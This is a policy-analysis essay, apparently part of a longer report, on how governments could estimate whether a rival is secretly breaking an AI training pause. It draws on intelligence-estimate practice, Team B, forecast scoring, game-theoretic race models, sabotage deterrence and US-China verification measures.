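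Repeating a search helps less when each attempt is likely to fail for the same reason. Three independent searches that each found nothing would reduce the 30% probability to 0.4%. But if the rival's data centre is underground, a satellite that missed it in March will probably miss it in April and May too, so the probability may be closer to 8%. The estimate also goes out of date. If an honest rival has a 5% chance of starting to cheat in any month, a probability of 8% rises to 13% after a month without a new search.

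### Words for probabilities

Intelligence agencies have usually reported their conclusions in words, which readers can easily misunderstand. Sherman Kent describes learning this in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In March 1951, the CIA board he sat on, which oversaw National Intelligence Estimates, called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds that meant. Kent had meant about 65%, which startled the official, because he and his staff had assumed much lower odds.

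Kent then asked the other board members what they had meant. They had all agreed to the wording, but their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%. The phrase had misled the readers and also hidden a disagreement among the writers.

Kent and a colleague proposed five standard grades:

- almost certain: 93%
- probable: 75%
- chances about even: 50%
- probably not: 30%
- almost certainly not: 7%

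Each of Kent's terms had a margin of between 5 and 12 percentage points. He wanted "possible" to mean only that something was neither certain nor impossible, and he didn't want anyone to strengthen it with words like "serious". Some colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought this gave language a false precision. Kent gave up on getting analysts to agree on a vocabulary. Wark's survey of analysts from about the same time, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, suggests that they needed one. It found general agreement on the meaning of "probable" but much disagreement about other terms.

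The US government now has an official scale, published in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Analytic Standards* (Intelligence Community Directive 203, 2015). The last column shows where the answers from the worked example fall.

| Range | Permitted terms | Worked example |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance; remote | |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely; highly improbable | 8%, after no alarm |
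| 20–45% | Unlikely; improbable | 30%, before the search |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 46%, after an alarm with a 5% prior |
| 55–80% | Likely; probable | |
| 80–95% | Very likely; highly probable | 87%, after an alarm |
| 95–99% | Almost certain; nearly certain | |

A phrase such as "very unlikely" covers a wide range of probabilities. It can mean a 1 in 20 chance that a rival is cheating or a 1 in 5 chance, and a government might well keep its pause in the first case and end it in the second. An estimate used to decide on a pause should therefore give the number as well as the phrase.

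ODNI also lets analysts state their confidence in a judgment, because a 30% estimate might come from months of inspections or from a guess. The agencies did this in their 2007 estimate on Iran. ODNI bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

The directive sets out a scale for probability but not for confidence. A 2019 paper from the National Intelligence University found that most agencies rate confidence as high, moderate or low but disagree about what each rating requires. All of them emphasise the quality of the sources, and some also consider the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. The paper gives "almost certainly" with low confidence as an example of a nonsensical combination. For a decision about a pause, analysts might more usefully say how much one plausible new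 finding could change the probability.

### Competing hypotheses

Analysts using Bayes' rule can still choose likelihood ratios that suit what they already believe. The CIA veteran Richards Heuer developed a method, analysis of competing hypotheses, that is meant to prevent this. Analysts list every plausible explanation, mark each piece of evidence as consistent or inconsistent with each one, and favour the explanation with the least evidence against it.

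A data centre running at full power during a pause could be training a model in secret, serving customers, or running agents that search for security flaws, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face breach. Full power is consistent with all three, so it doesn't favour any of them. An analyst who considered only secret training might mistake it for confirmation.

Counting the marks can still mislead, because five copies of one rumour produce five marks and a weak inconsistency counts as much as a strong one. There is also little evidence that the method makes analysts more accurate. In a 2018 experiment by David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami, intelligence analysts trained in the method did slightly worse on a probability task than analysts without the training. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up correctly, then averaging across analysts, helped far more.

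### Team B

Another remedy is to bring in outsiders, but the report from the best-known American attempt was wrong on important points where the official estimate was closer to the truth.

In 1975 a board of outside advisers to President Ford proposed a competing analysis of Soviet strategic weapons because it thought the CIA and other agencies were underestimating them. The CIA's director, William Colby, put it off, but his successor, George Bush, agreed to it. Three outside panels, together called Team B, examined the secret evidence in 1976. Two considered technical questions, and the third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, considered what Soviet leaders wanted.

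Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), the third panel's report, states that the panel's members were "deliberately selected" from analysts with a "more somber view" of the Soviet threat. It concluded that Soviet leaders sought military superiority and thought they could fight and win a nuclear war. Under Bayes' rule, this verdict was weak evidence that the threat was greater than the agencies believed. A panel chosen for its pessimism would probably have reached a pessimistic verdict either way, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1. The panel's arguments could still be good, but readers had to judge them separately.

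Some of the panel's estimates were poor. It expected the Soviet Union to have built perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, and the true figure was about half that. The United States had also found no Soviet system in service that could detect submarines without using sound. Because the Soviet Union had spent so much on researching such systems, Team B suggested that this absence could imply that some were already in use. This is the error described above, in which failing to find something makes it seem more likely to exist. The historian Raymond Garthoff later wrote that virtually all of the panel's criticisms "proved to be wrong", according to the encyclopedia article *Team B*.

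The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978) reviewed how the exercise was run but did not judge who was right about the Soviet Union. The committee considered outside review legitimate and found the two technical panels constructive, but it thought the third panel's membership had "predetermined" the outcome. The agencies had also sent fairly junior analysts to debate famous opponents, and someone leaked a one-sided account to the press. The committee rejected a newspaper claim that Team B had completely reversed the official estimate, so the damage to the estimate was probably smaller than the publicity suggested. Senator Gary Hart went further than his colleagues and called the exercise camouflage for a political effort to make the estimate bleaker.

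Team B's defenders have a reasonable case, because official forecasts had been too low for years, as Wohlstetter pointed out in 1974. The table compares several of those forecasts with the actual number of Soviet ICBM launchers. The figures come from the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*.

| Estimate | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 400–700 by 1969 | 858 |
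| 1964 | 400–700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| 1965 | 500–800 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| 1966 | 800–1,200 by mid-1976 | 1,601 |

The 1965 forecast assumed that Soviet leaders wanted only enough missiles to deter an attack. Team B called this kind of mistake "mirror-imaging", or expecting a rival to think as Americans would. In *Team B*, Pipes (1986) blames analysts for relying on satellites and other technical sources while ignoring Soviet military writing about how to win a nuclear war. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) argues that American assessments still have some of the faults Team B identified. An American analyst who assumes that Beijing fears uncontrolled AI as much as Anthropic does, or as little as Washington does, could be making the same mistake.

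Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan also defended the choice of members. He argued that the purpose was to find out why past estimates had been too low, and that a similar exercise in 1962 would sensibly have recruited people who had doubted the missile gap. His argument justifies including pessimists, but not excluding everyone else. The agencies had also begun correcting themselves before 1976. Their 1970 forecasts ran from 1,350 to 2,100 launchers. That range included the eventual figure but was too wide to be much use.

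### Keeping score

Moynihan proposed judging rival analysts by how well they had predicted recent events. Agencies can do this only if analysts record their probabilities and somebody later checks them against what happened. A CIA collection on the Soviet Union includes 1976 and 1989 evaluations of strategic forecasts, but an analyst could not learn much about recent mistakes from two reviews in 13 years.

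A common measure is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. An analyst who gives a violation an 87% chance scores 0.02 if there was one and 0.76 if there wasn't. An analyst who answers 50% scores 0.25 either way. One forecast proves very little, so a fair comparison needs dozens.

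Secret violations may take years to come to light, if they ever do, so agencies could score their analysts on questions with quicker answers. Examples are whether Moonshot will release K3's successor by the end of January 2027, and what CAISI will estimate that model's lag to be in months. A good record on these questions would be some reason to trust an analyst's other probabilities. But release dates involve much less deliberate deception than a hidden training run, so skill at predicting one may not carry over to the other.

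These remedies all require analysts willing to give an unwelcome answer. Curlee (2026) argues in *What They Want to Hear* that American intelligence staff are learning to keep quiet from firings and withdrawn security clearances. If analysts leave out their doubts, a president will think they agree when they don't, much as readers of the Yugoslavia estimate did.

### A model estimate

The following estimate is invented, but an agency in Washington or Beijing could write one like it. Three months into a pause, the agency wants to know whether its rival has carried out a training run above the agreed limit. It starts from a 30% probability that the rival has, and considers five findings. The percentages for each finding account for the findings above it.

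| Finding | Chance if the rival is training | Chance if it is honest | Likelihood ratio | Probability so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The search raised an alarm about one data centre | 80% | 5% | 16 | 87% |
| Four newspapers reported a secret run, all citing one anonymous post (counted once) | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 91% |
| No employee reported a violation | 70% | 98% | 0.71 | 88% |
| Inspectors, admitted after nine days, found the chips serving customers | 30% | 75% | 0.4 | 75% |
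| The rival released no new model | 95% | 95% | 1 | 75% |

The inspection counts for less than it might because nine days would have given the rival time to move the work elsewhere. The rest of the estimate fits in a second table:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Judgment | The rival has likely broken the pause (about 75%). |
| Confidence | Low. The judgment depends mainly on one alarm. |
| Main assumption | The search's 5% false-alarm rate, measured on data centres at home, also applies to the rival's. |
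| First dissent | One agency starts from 5%, because the rival kept two earlier agreements. The same findings bring it to 27% (unlikely). |
| Second dissent | Another agency puts the false-alarm rate at 15%, because the rival's data centres are built differently. Its answer is 49% (roughly even chance). |
| What would raise the probability | An intercepted order to continue training, if ten times as likely from a violator, would raise it to 97%. A new model too capable to have existed before the pause would also raise it. |
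| What would lower it | Records accounting for all the chips' working hours, if ten times as likely from an honest rival, would lower it to 23%. |
| Next review | In one month, or after any new finding. |

More evidence about this rival's past conduct might narrow the first dissent, but people could reasonably go on disagreeing about the prior. The agencies could settle much of the second dissent by testing the search on data centres that are built to the rival's design and whose use they already know, perhaps in a third country.

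## Deciding whether to pause, stay paused or resume

In the model estimate, the agencies put the probability of a violation at 75%, 49% and 27%. A president deciding whether to resume training also has to consider how bad each possible mistake would be.

### When to act on a probability

Let p be the probability that the rival is cheating. Resuming is a mistake if the rival has kept the pause, at a cost B. Staying paused is a mistake if the rival is cheating, at a cost C. On average, resuming costs (1 − p)B and staying paused costs pC, so resuming is the better choice when

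p > B / (B + C)

Only the ratio of the two losses matters. The table applies the rule to the earlier case, in which one alarm raised the suspicion from 5% to 46%.

| What the government fears most | B | C | Threshold | Cost of resuming at 46% | Cost of staying at 46% | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being overtaken | 1 | 4 | 20% | 0.54 | 1.84 | Resume |
| Restarting the race | 4 | 1 | 80% | 2.16 | 0.46 | Stay paused |

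These two governments agree on all the evidence but act in opposite ways. The three agencies' estimates all fall between 20% and 80%, so the government with the lower threshold would resume on any of them, and the one with the higher threshold would resume on none. The agencies' disagreement affects the decision only if the threshold is between 27% and 75%, that is, if neither mistake is more than about three times as bad as the other. A president might therefore settle the threshold before ordering another month of analysis.

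C should include only the harm that resuming would prevent. If a rival is about to build an AI that nobody can control, resuming may not prevent much. B should include the rival's reaction to the restart. In the earlier example of a developer that prefers a joint pause, pausing together was worth 3, racing alone 2, both racing 1 and pausing alone 0. C is then 1, the difference between both racing and pausing alone. With an honest rival, B is 1 (3 minus 2) if the rival never notices the restart, and 2 (3 minus 1) if it notices and resumes too. The rival's reaction therefore raises the threshold from 50% to 67%.

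People disagree widely about how bad it would be to fall behind a rival or to resume racing needlessly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if lagging behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Such officials would have a low threshold for resuming. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, so they would treat a needless return to racing as extremely harmful. Officials can also adjust their estimates of these harms to suit a decision they have already made, which is a good reason to write the threshold down before the first alarm.

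The same comparison applies to starting a pause, where p is the probability that the rival would cheat. A government that keeps monitoring the rival risks the full harm C only if it detects cheating too late. In the earlier example, the chance of late detection with a 7-month lag was 26%. If B is 1 and C is 4, the expected harm from a cheating rival falls to 0.26 × 4 = 1.04, and the threshold for p rises from 20% to 49%. The true threshold is somewhat lower, because this calculation ignores false alarms and assumes that cheating detected in time does no harm. Still, good monitoring can justify a pause with a rival that may well cheat.

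A government that already has an alarm can often wait for more evidence. Suppose the government that fears being overtaken can run a second, independent search within a month and will resume only if that search also raises an alarm. Its average cost from wrong decisions would be

0.46 × 0.2 × 4 + 0.54 × 0.05 × 1 = 0.40

That is less than the 0.54 for resuming at once. Waiting is worthwhile if the extra month does less than about a tenth of the total harm of being cheated. A leader with several months to spare could probably accept the extra month, but one with a single month might not.

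### False alarms over repeated reviews

Repeated reviews can end a pause through a false alarm even if each review is fairly reliable. If each quarterly review uses a search that wrongly flags one honest rival in 20, an honest rival has a 0.95^8 = 66% chance of passing all eight reviews in a two-year pause. A pause that ends at the first alarm therefore has a 34% chance of collapsing even though nobody cheats. If the rival runs equally good reviews and follows the same rule, that chance rises to 56%.

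| Rule for ending the pause | Collapse within two years, one side reviewing | Collapse, both sides reviewing | Violations detected per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| First alarm, quarterly reviews | 34% | 56% | 80% |
| First alarm, monthly reviews | 71% | 91% | 80% |
| Two independent alarms at one quarterly review | 2% | 4% | 64% |

(The collapse figures assume that both sides are honest and that errors at different reviews are unrelated.)

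Reviewing monthly would catch a violation sooner but make a collapse much more likely, unless each search became more accurate. Requiring a second alarm cuts the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.25% per review, but it also lowers the detection rate from 80% to 64% (0.8 × 0.8). With quarterly reviews, the average violation would go undetected for about one month longer. The leader in the earlier worked example had only one month to spare, so this rule would use all of it.

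The two searches also have to be independent. If an honest rival that sets off the first search has a 50% chance of setting off the second, perhaps because the same type of cooling equipment causes a false alarm in both, the chance of collapse in the one-sided case rises from 2% to 18%.

After one alarm, when the probability is 46%, a government with a 20% threshold would resume, while one with an 80% threshold would wait for a second, independent alarm to raise it to 93%. A government with a low threshold will end many pauses by mistake.

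Ending a pause at the first alarm also ignores the rival's record. If the estimated chance that the rival is cheating starts at 5%, a clean review lowers it to about 1%, and an alarm at the next review raises it to only 15%, below even the lower threshold. This calculation holds only if the rival is unlikely to have started cheating between the two reviews.

### Cooperation when cheating is hard to see

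In *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984), Edward Green and Robert Porter studied a similar problem in cartels, where firms agree to produce less to keep prices high. No firm can see how much the others produce. It sees only the market price, which falls if someone cheats but also if demand is weak.

In their model, the firms cooperate until the price falls below an agreed trigger, then all compete for a fixed period before cooperating again. The prospect of a price war deters every firm from cheating, but price wars still happen when demand is weak enough to push the price below the trigger. The firms compete even when they can work out that nobody cheated, because cheating would be profitable if they ignored low prices.

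The same reasoning applies to false alarms in a pause. Suppose a rival gains g from cheating for one quarter and loses L if the pause ends. At each review, an honest rival has a 5% chance of losing L and a cheating one has an 80% chance. Cheating is therefore not worthwhile if g is less than 0.75L. If the government requires two alarms before ending the pause, this limit falls to about 0.64L. Requiring the second alarm reduces deterrence by roughly a seventh but removes 95% of the false alarms, which is a good trade-off unless the rival is strongly tempted or the leader is short of time.

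Firms in a cartel can return to their old output after a price war, but developers who resume after a pause can't easily undo three months of training. Even a short, mistaken resumption would leave both sides with stronger models and perhaps a different lag.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, analyse AI developers who observe each other late but without error. Two profit-seeking firms each choose how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Fudenberg and Koh find three outcomes:

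- If the risk is low, the firms race, because each gains more from racing than from keeping pace with safety research.
- If the risk is high, they can sustain a slower pace even if each firm's newest models stay hidden for a long time.
- If the risk is in between, they can sustain it only if hidden models come to light soon enough. Each firm threatens to race forever once it finds that the other has raced.

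The table solves their condition for one illustrative case, in which the risk of disaster is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety research. (A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, the discount rate is 3, and safety research advances at half the top speed of AI development.)

| Disaster rate | Longest delay in observation that sustains a slower pace |
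|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any |

The units of time are arbitrary, so the delays can't be read as months. But increasing the danger by half, from 0.6 to 0.9, makes the tolerable delay about seven times longer. Parties that both believe racing is very dangerous can therefore cooperate with worse intelligence about each other, and convincing a rival of the danger might support a pause as much as another surveillance satellite would.

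The threat to race forever works in this model because there are no false alarms. If each quarterly review had a 5% chance of a false alarm, a pause enforced by this threat would last about five years on average, even if both sides were honest. Green and Porter's temporary punishments suit uncertain evidence better, although they would be only partly temporary here because capabilities gained by training during a punishment would remain after it ended.

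One of Fudenberg and Koh's equilibria also bears on Salib's argument that China won't accept permanent second place. In this equilibrium, a firm that is behind develops at full speed until it catches up, while the leader may slow down to wait for it. Under an agreement like this, a follower that kept training would not be cheating. Such an agreement might appeal to Beijing, but it would require a reliable estimate of when the two sides had drawn level.

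### Whether better information makes a race safer

Better estimates of a rival's capability help to enforce a pause, but without a pause they can make a race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) reaches this conclusion with a simple model. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

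A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 1, losing the race is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, with e = 1 and µ = 2. If each team knows only its own capability, its best safety level is half its capability. If both capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1.

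| Capabilities | Disaster risk if each team knows only its own | Disaster risk if both are public |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.4 | 25% | 90% |
| 1.5 and 0.5 | 25% | 0% |

The leader drops nearly all its precautions if it learns that the rival is close, but can take full precautions if it learns that the rival is far behind. Averaged over all possible capabilities, the risk is 33% with private information and 42% with public information. If neither team knows even its own capability, the risk is zero in this example, because a team that doesn't know whether it is ahead gains too little by taking fewer precautions.

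The ranking of public and private information can reverse. If e and µ are both 0.5, so the teams are less hostile but gain more from skimping on safety, the average risk is 78% with private information and 67% with public information. Total ignorance is still the safest case, at 50%.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax one strong assumption, that the team with the highest score always wins. In their model, a state whose score is d higher than its rival's wins with probability

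1 / (1 + e^(−md))

where e is now the mathematical constant and m measures how decisive a lead is. If m is very large, this becomes the model of Armstrong and colleagues. If m is small, luck matters more. For the values that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public information is more dangerous than private information when m is above 6 and safer when it is below 6. At m = 6, a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time and a lead of 0.5 about 95%. Cutting corners to gain a small lead is less tempting when the lead might not matter.

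It is hard to say whether m is above or below 6 in the AI race. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be high when a technology improves on an existing one and low when researchers must still search widely for something that works. This suggests that m is higher for training larger models by familiar methods than for finding new methods. The present gap may also be in the dangerous range. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University called it "narrow and fragile" in ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

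A wide gap can also be unsafe. When rivals are only moderately hostile, a laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up, according to *Safety Not Guaranteed*. But Emery-Xu and colleagues, summarising an earlier version of that work, say that a larger gap increases the risk when rivals are very hostile. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), position in the race also affected unsafe choices. This is weak support because the race was short and stylised and the finding came from exploratory analyses.

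Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the missile gap as a case where private information was dangerous. They argue that the United States took risks because it believed it was far behind, and might not have taken them if the Soviet Union had proved its claims. The timing fits the model poorly because, by their own figures, the United States had only 40 missiles when it discovered in 1961 that it was ahead. Most of the buildup came after that, when the model would predict less racing.

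The assumptions of both models limit what they imply for a pause:

- The parties know the rules of the race and never receive false information. An inflated estimate can make a distant rival look close and cause the same rush, which better intelligence would prevent.
- They choose their precautions once. They cannot agree to stop, watch each other and respond to a breach.
- A disaster harms everyone equally, and each side expects the other to calculate its own best choice.

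Fudenberg and Koh drop the second assumption and conclude that hidden capabilities make cooperation harder. The results are compatible, because knowing who is ahead may be dangerous when rivals are close and have no agreement, while enforcing an agreement requires knowing who is training. Negotiators might therefore exchange records of training runs first and be more careful about sharing the scores of unreleased models. They would still need to share some information about capabilities, since a leader has to know how far behind its rival is to judge how long it can safely pause.

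### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

A state could also try to stop a rival by force. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state makes a dangerous bid for AI dominance, its rivals sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres. The prospect of sabotage is meant to deter states from trying. Unlike a pause, this doesn't need a treaty, but states would still have to estimate what a rival is training and how close it is to success.

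Critics object that a state cannot reliably deter what it cannot observe. To strike a dangerous project, the state has to know that it exists, where it is and when it is about to succeed. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that as violations require less computing power, finding hidden computing capacity is the first part of verification to fail. A strike that destroyed the data centre where a model was trained might still fail to stop the threat, because a copy of the model could survive.

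Supporters can reply that the largest training runs need the most visible sites, and that even an uncertain threat of sabotage may deter a rival. This argument is reasonable for a site like Colossus 2 but not for a breakthrough that needs few chips. A state that expects sabotage also has a strong reason to hide, bury or disperse its data centres, which would make estimates of its capability less accurate.

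The threshold should be much higher for an attack than for resuming training. If bombing an innocent data centre is ten times as bad as failing to stop a guilty one, an attack is justified only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or 91%. The single alarm that gave 46% would fall far short, and two independent alarms, at 93%, would barely pass. A threat to attack on weaker evidence is either not credible or reckless.

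Sabotage might also be a last resort within an agreement. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lists disrupting prohibited development as a means of enforcement, alongside sanctions and visa bans. Under the treaty, countries would at least have inspections and chip records to draw on before anyone considered an attack.

### Limiting the damage of a mistake

**Consultation before resuming.** After an alarm, a government can ask its rival for an explanation that would be hard to fake. Suppose it requests records that account for all the working hours of the suspicious data centre's chips. In this invented example, an honest rival supplies convincing records 90% of the time and a cheating one 9% of the time. Convincing records would lower the probability of cheating from 46% to 8%, and a failure to supply them would raise it to 88%. In either case, the governments with thresholds of 20%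 and 80% would then make the same choice as each other.

A plain denial is almost no evidence that a rival is complying, because honest and cheating rivals would both issue one. A cheating rival can also use talks to gain time, as the INF dispute showed, so the request needs a deadline that falls before the leader's remaining margin runs out. Scher and colleagues propose an Executive Council that would begin with only the United States and China, partly so that the parties could change the agreement quickly.

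Talks between the two sides also need the right people. A dispute over chip records, for example, would need people on both sides who could read them. At talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials, which Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes as a mismatch.

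A government can prepare to resume AI development while staying paused. For the government that most fears a renewed race, B is 4 and C is 1. Suppose recalling staff and readying chips would cause a loss of 0.2 if the rival is honest and prevent half the harm if it is cheating. Preparing is then justified when the probability of cheating is above 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5) = 29%. At a probability of 46%, this government should prepare but stay paused. Further steps could be a small training run and then a full one, each with a higher threshold. The rival may mistake the preparations for cheating, so it would be safer to announce them and say what would reverse them.

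**Agreed data exchange.** If each side declares its chips, large training runs and planned movements of equipment, fewer innocent activities will set off alarms. Suppose this cuts the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% and leaves the detection rate at 80%. The chance that eight quarterly reviews end an honest pause then falls from 34% to 8%, and a single alarm would raise a 5% suspicion to 81%, enough to satisfy both thresholds. Where a government can get such an exchange, it is better than waiting for a second alarm, because it doesn't reduce detection. However, the declarations may reveal secrets, which is the conflict Coe and Vaynman described.

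A useful exchange also needs shared definitions. Before the US-China talks planned for September, the analyst Paul Triolo expected negotiators to seek agreement on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the two presidents agreed to use the term "super intelligence" at the Washington summit that month. This gives both sides a common term, but a trigger also needs a definition that engineers can test.

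Arms control agreements since 1972 have barred countries from interfering with each other's national technical means of verification, such as surveillance satellites. That year's Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty also banned deliberate concealment that would impede this monitoring and set up a standing commission where each side could raise questions about compliance. An AI agreement could similarly forbid jamming satellites or hiding a data centre's cooling equipment and power lines.

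An agreement that banned concealment would make concealment more informative. Today an honest company might cover its cooling equipment to keep competitors from estimating its capacity. Far fewer honest companies would do so under a ban, so a covered cooling plant would be stronger evidence of a violation. The ban would help less with small sites, which look ordinary without any concealment.

The US and China agreed in May 2026 to hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In late September, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. The White House fact sheet on the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), called it a "bilateral communication channel", according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). CBS News' *Trump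 and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the agreement and said they would speed up work on military crisis communications.

A hotline between Washington and Beijing could prevent some false alarms. Washington could tell Beijing, for example, that a busy data centre was searching for security flaws after an accident, not training a model. But Beijing could not check that explanation from the message alone, and a government breaking a pause could send the same message. The hotline would be much more useful if each message came with something the other side could verify, such as chip records or an offer to admit inspectors.
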